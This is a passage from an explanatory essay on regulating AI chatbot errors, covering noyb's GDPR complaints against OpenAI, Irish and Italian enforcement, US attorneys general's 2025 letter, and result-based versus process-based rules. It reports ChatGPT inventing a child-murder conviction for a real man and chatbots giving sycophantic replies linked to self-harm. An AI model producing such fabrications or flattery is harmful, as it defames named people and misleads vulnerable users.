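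A researcher could also run an experiment in which one random group reads that engineers can quickly correct false statements about people, another reads that they can't, and both then choose between possible laws. It would be cheaper to start with the Searchlight Institute's dataset, which covers both how people think chatbots work and their attitudes to AI. A researcher could use it to check whether people who think chatbots look up answers in a database want different rules from people who think chatbots predict words.

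### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

European data protection law, as written, gives Ben what he wants. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction and ask what data an organisation holds about them. EU law has required accuracy since 1995, when a clerk could usually correct a wrong birthday by changing a file.

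In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb tested this law on ChatGPT. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes a public figure who asked the chatbot for his birthday and repeatedly got wrong dates. OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase them, saying that correction was not possible. In the terms used earlier, it offered containment instead of repair. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also block all other information about him.

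The group did not assume the fix was easy. Its lawyer, Maartje de Graaf, argued that a system that can't produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals", which is closer to Carla's position than to Ben's. A person can therefore demand a strict result from a company while doubting that the company can deliver it, because the company can also comply with the law by no longer generating the data.

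noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, did ask for a technical repair. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model to eliminate inaccurate results about him, and suggested a fine.

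Deleting the output would remove the text of one conversation and leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning could make the story rarer but couldn't rule it out. There was probably no false record to correct either, because, as Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, a hallucination is new content and not a copy of a mistake in the training data. Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. If a statement doesn't, the duty of accuracy doesn't apply to it.

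The request for fine-tuning is weak evidence of what anyone at noyb believed about the technology, because lawyers ask for the remedies the law provides. In the complaint, noyb acknowledged that a newer version of ChatGPT, which could search the web, might be less likely to repeat the story. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, the chatbot stopped producing it, though Holmen and noyb remained concerned that the model might have retained false information about him.

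Adding web search probably helped many people who never complained. Suppose a chatbot gets 100,000 questions a month about private individuals and invents something in 2% of its answers, each about a different person. If one victim in a hundred finds out and complains, and the company corrects every one of those errors, 1,980 of the 2,000 false answers remain. If web search instead cuts the rate to 0.2%, 200 remain. People can use a right to correction only if they learn of the error, and Holmen learned of his only because he typed in his own name.

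The GDPR's text may allow a regulator to accept this kind of reduction, because it requires every reasonable step rather than perfect accuracy. A regulator could decide that adding web search was a reasonable step OpenAI should have taken sooner, that it was enough, or that OpenAI must also make the model decline to answer when a search finds nothing about the person.

### Where the complaints ended up

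No regulator has yet answered that question. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin office as its main one. noyb argued that the office mostly did sales work and that the real decisions about ChatGPT were made in the United States, but both complaints went to Ireland. The Austrian one reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year. Ireland was still handling Holmen's complaint in October 2026, according to Jansen.

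Italy's regulator, the Garante, came closest to ruling on the accuracy duty. It temporarily barred ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that the fine concerned matters such as the legal basis for training, privacy notices and age checks. The Garante considered the accuracy breach to be continuing, which put it under the Irish regulator's jurisdiction, so it sent that part of the file to Ireland.

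OpenAI had told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, about several measures to reduce or contain errors. It tried to remove inaccurate information during training, taught models to refuse requests for sensitive information about individuals, and let users report errors and request corrections. The Garante also stressed that OpenAI should tell users plainly that ChatGPT produces text by probability and that the result may be wrong.

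In March, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on OpenAI's appeal. It held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case once Ireland took the lead, whether or not the alleged breaches were already over. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when ChatGPT was launched.

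A third person, who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used for training, did reach a settlement. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a specific item, such as an email address, but couldn't find every mention of the person. It found no trace of the person's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

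That filter may protect privacy, but it doesn't make ChatGPT more accurate. It has no effect on models that OpenAI has already trained. A later model trained on less text about someone has less information to draw on when a user asks about that person, so it will avoid errors only if it declines to answer or looks the answer up.

Regulators got much faster results when they asked for things a company could do without making a language model more truthful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. It also reports that Ireland persuaded Meta to pause its AI training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year and to add safeguards before resuming.

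### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories raised a different kind of error. They wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, about chatbot conversations that they linked to self-harm and violence. The cases included the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The attorneys general complained of "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or encourage false beliefs.

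The attorneys general wanted safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* quotes them asking the companies to "mitigate the harm" from harmful replies. They were asking the companies to reduce and contain the harm, which doesn't presume that anyone can rule out a harmful reply.

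Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the attorneys general's letter relied on existing state laws that require sellers to warn customers of risks and avoid marketing defective products. Those laws suit a car with a bad brake cable, because the maker can recall the car and replace the cable.

A recall can work for a chatbot if an update caused the problem, as when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But even the version it restored flattered users to some degree. A recall procedure would therefore help when a model suddenly gets worse, but much less when every available version has the same fault.

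| Demand or offer | Remedy | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian complaint, 2024 | Correct or erase a wrong birthday | Repair |
| OpenAI's reply to it | Block answers about the man | Containment |
| Holmen's complaint, 2025 | Fine-tune the model to eliminate false results about him | Repair, though fine-tuning can promise only reduction |
| Italian regulator | Tell users that answers may be wrong | Containment, if users then check |
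| Attorneys general, 2025 | Testing, recalls and warnings | Reduction and containment |

### Demanding a result or demanding a process

A rule can require a result, such as "say nothing false about a named person", or a process, such as "test the product and report what you find". Most recent rules and proposals for AI require a process. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (2026), the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which brings duties of risk management and transparency. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) also advises companies on AI products before launch, a voluntary arrangement it compares to a regulatory sandbox, where companies can work through problems with officials before release.

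The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but it sets no number. In practice a provider will choose a level and defend it as appropriate, so the duty works mostly as a rule about process, even though it sounds like a demand for a result. Omitting a number is sensible because the law covers everything from exam marking to border control, and no single figure would fit.

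Errors can continue under any of these rules.

| Rule | Example | How errors can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Required result | No false statements about named people | The company breaks the rule and pays the fine |
| Testing | A government review before release | The tests miss the failure, as OpenAI's missed flattery |
| Disclosure | A notice that answers may be wrong | Users ignore it |
| Incident reports | Robotaxi firms report violations to a regulator | Nobody notices the error, so nobody reports it |
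| Liability | Air Canada had to compensate a misinformed passenger | Victims who don't know about the error can't sue |

The best argument for laws that demand results is that companies invest in meeting them. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut two exhaust pollutants by 90% for the 1975 model year. The carmakers objected that they lacked the technology, and officials and Congress postponed the deadline several times. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and the limits took full effect around 1981. A law that only required carmakers to test their exhausts and publish the figures would probably have achieved less.

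The argument applies well to AI companies, which have many other uses for their money and little reason to spend it on fixing an error that mostly harms strangers. OpenAI said in 2024 that accuracy was still "an area of active research". A company fined each time its model invented a criminal record for someone would probably do that research faster, and would have a reason to let the model answer "I don't know" even if that lowered its benchmark scores.

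The exhaust rule was workable for three reasons. It set a limit on pollution instead of requiring perfectly clean exhaust, inspectors could measure emissions with a machine, and carmakers couldn't comply by selling cars that wouldn't start. A rule about AI errors would need equivalent features.

Suppose a regulator allows at most five false statements per 1,000 questions about public figures. Chatbot A answers 900 of the questions and gets 9 wrong, while chatbot B answers 100 and gets 1 wrong. Both have a 1% error rate, but only B passes, because it declines the other 900 questions. If the regulator also requires a chatbot to answer at least 800 questions, neither chatbot can pass without lowering its error rate. The regulator might drop the second requirement for private people like Holmen, since declining to answer questions about them does them no harm.

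Invented court cases are the easiest AI errors to measure. A regulator could forbid legal research products from showing any citation that fails a database lookup, test thousands of answers automatically after every update, and expect companies to comply. This would make the seller responsible for catching invented citations, whereas court rules make whoever signs the brief responsible. Checking whether statements about people are true takes human graders, who would have to start again with each new model.

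Process rules have an advantage for errors that are hard to measure, because an official can quickly see whether a company ran a test or reported an incident. Reports also let a regulator notice that a fix may have failed, as with Waymo's school bus update. Anna expected that update to fix the problem, so she would have had no reason to keep counting incidents.
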